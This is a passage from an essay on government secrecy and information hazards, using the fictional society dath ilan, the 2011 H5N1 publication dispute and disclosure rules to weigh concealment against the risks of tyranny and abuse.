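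Bostrom describes a related danger, the *norm hazard*, which is the risk that true information will upset the shared expectations that sustain a good social norm. In a country with little corruption, people usually do best by being honest. If they learn that many others are cheating, honesty starts to look foolish, and more of them cheat. A government could use this risk to justify hiding its scandals. But concealment can create the same hazard if people discover it. Citizens who learned that their most trusted officials had misled them for generations might stop trusting honest institutions too, and dath ilan, which depends on trust, would have more to lose than most countries. *Official Secrecy* argues that concealment already weakens the legitimacy of real states and encourages paranoid thinking.

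Secrecy also puts people at risk if they learn too much. Bostrom calls this a *knowing-too-much hazard*, and his worst example is the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia, which marked the whole intellectual class for extermination. Dath ilan treats people like Vellam far better by sending them to a comfortable laboratory, but he still has to live where the government wants him because of something he worked out.

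The worst possible abuse would be a permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian regimes have not lasted partly because new leaders often relaxed the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao. People could also compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries, and a world government would remove that comparison. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

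Hiding history would also stop people from comparing the present with the past. People who had never heard of a free press or a successful revolution would have to think of these ideas themselves. They might well do so, since others once did, and people have often rebelled without knowing much history. But dath ilan combines a hidden past with a single world government and extensive surveillance. If a bad government took over this system, its subjects would have lost many of the usual ways to recognise and remove it.

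### Survival as a reason

The obvious reply is that people can win back lost rights if they survive, but extinction would end everyone's freedom. Gabriel Schoenfeld, an American writer on national security, used a less extreme version of this argument to defend the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project, calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance." The argument is even stronger if some future invention would destroy civilisation by default, as the vulnerable world hypothesis holds.

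The reply assumes that the lost rights are recoverable. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding progress cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 6% but created a 5% chance of permanent tyranny among the societies that survived. The chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes either outcome, would rise from 10% to almost 11%. If the chance of tyranny were only 1%, the total would fall from 10% to about 7%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but anyone who defends secrecy by appealing to existential risk has to count both extinction and permanent tyranny.

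Mokrosinska also warns in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that if survival takes priority over citizens' right to know once a danger passes some threshold, the threshold may not stay fixed. Officials can argue that each unforeseen threat calls for a lower one. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to withhold Cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always seem exceptional, so their minutes might never be released within 30 years. Existential risks make this problem worse, because even a tiny chance of losing everything can seem serious enough to pass any threshold.

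Mokrosinska suggests that emergency secrecy can be *vindicated* without being justified, a distinction she takes from the philosopher David Owen. Officials who break the normal rules have no authority to do so, but the community may later find no reason to regret what they did. It can only make that judgment if it learns what was hidden, as people learned of the atomic bomb project in 1945, so a society that never recovers its history can't vindicate the people who hid it.

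### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The American government had helped pay for both studies. When the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that people might misuse.

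The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. It feared that misuse, or an accident in another laboratory, could start a severe pandemic. The government announced this advice in December 2011 and promised to look for a way to send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board had no power to censor anyone, but the journals delayed publication.

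The board was trying to hide only the method for making the virus spread through the air. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and even the shortened papers would have confirmed that it could be done. If Wiener was right that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, then the more valuable secret about the virus was already public.

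In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, many of them flu researchers, to Geneva. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they saw no practical way to share them only with the right people. Countries with outbreaks also had a claim to the results, since they supplied the virus samples that foreign laboratories depended on.

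The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new evidence. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm, and now saw more benefit in releasing them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the meeting had been more about getting out of a difficult situation than weighing the risks. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

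There's no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper. That doesn't prove the second decision was right, because few people had the skill to use the details, and somebody still might. The dispute made both papers famous, which was a clear attention hazard. Its most useful result may have been a new American policy, issued as the board was meeting, that required agencies to look for dangerous research among the projects they were funding or considering. Agencies can then change an experiment before it produces any results to hide.

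The process met Thompson's conditions fairly well. The public knew who was deciding, that the board wanted to withhold details and why, and that six members disagreed with the final decision. But the National Institutes of Health, the government agency that had funded the work, also ran the board that advised the government on it. Most of the people a pandemic would have threatened lived in countries with little influence over the outcome.

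### Reviewers, deadlines and dissenters

A government that keeps dangerous secrets can limit abuse by letting people outside the executive review them. Sagar doubts that this is enough, because the executive controls what the reviewers see. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, for example, learned about a secret wiretapping programme from the press. American courts can examine classified documents but usually defer to the agencies. Members of a secret committee can't disclose what they learn, so a majority from the president's party can keep an abuse hidden.

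Successive reviews of an old secret may be less independent than they look. In an example from Bostrom, drivers on the way to a music festival reach a junction, and each has a two-thirds chance of knowing the correct turn. If the first two turn right, the third sensibly follows them even if she remembers the turn as left, and so does everyone behind her. Reviewers who see earlier verdicts could repeat them in the same way, and if each of the first two reviewers has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, both will be wrong one time in nine. Having each reviewer decide before reading the others' conclusions would help.

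Disclosure deadlines instead let the public judge for itself once the danger has passed. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that such a time would come for every secret, but admitted that it was hard to set one for defence and foreign relations. Officials can also destroy the evidence first, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales in the 1980s. Their successors may also withhold records. President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones, shortly before the release of Ronald Reagan's. Historians expected Reagan's papers to cover Iran-Contra. Barack Obama revoked the order in 2009.

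Automatic declassification requires those who want to keep a secret to justify it. Another Obama order, from 2009, required most historically valuable records to be declassified after 25 years unless an agency obtained an exemption. Agencies could exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and the key design concepts of such weapons could stay secret for more than 50 years. This exception is sensible, but it covers the kind of danger that supporters of hiding progress have in mind.

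A deadline for publishing secrets would work better for an AI company than for dath ilan. The company's secret test results lose most of their importance once newer models overtake them, so it could publish them within months or years. Dath ilan stopped the progress it was hiding, so its old records would reveal just as much after a century.

Protected dissent lets insiders object without leaking. Since 1998, American intelligence employees have had a legal route for taking urgent concerns to Congress, though the law doesn't let them take secrets to the press. Since the Vietnam War, the State Department has had a channel for diplomats to criticise policy internally. Such channels may reduce the unilateralist's curse by giving a worried insider something to try before she acts alone. But they fail if the people who receive the complaint are responsible for the abuse or powerless to stop it.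 Sagar concludes that democracies end up relying on leaks, and therefore on the judgment and character of leakers.

In Brennan's story, dath ilan has a more drastic safeguard. Its citizens rehearse overthrowing the government every year. Vellam finds this odd because he thinks they have never had to do it for real. But their history is hidden, so neither he nor his neighbours could know whether an earlier generation had to.
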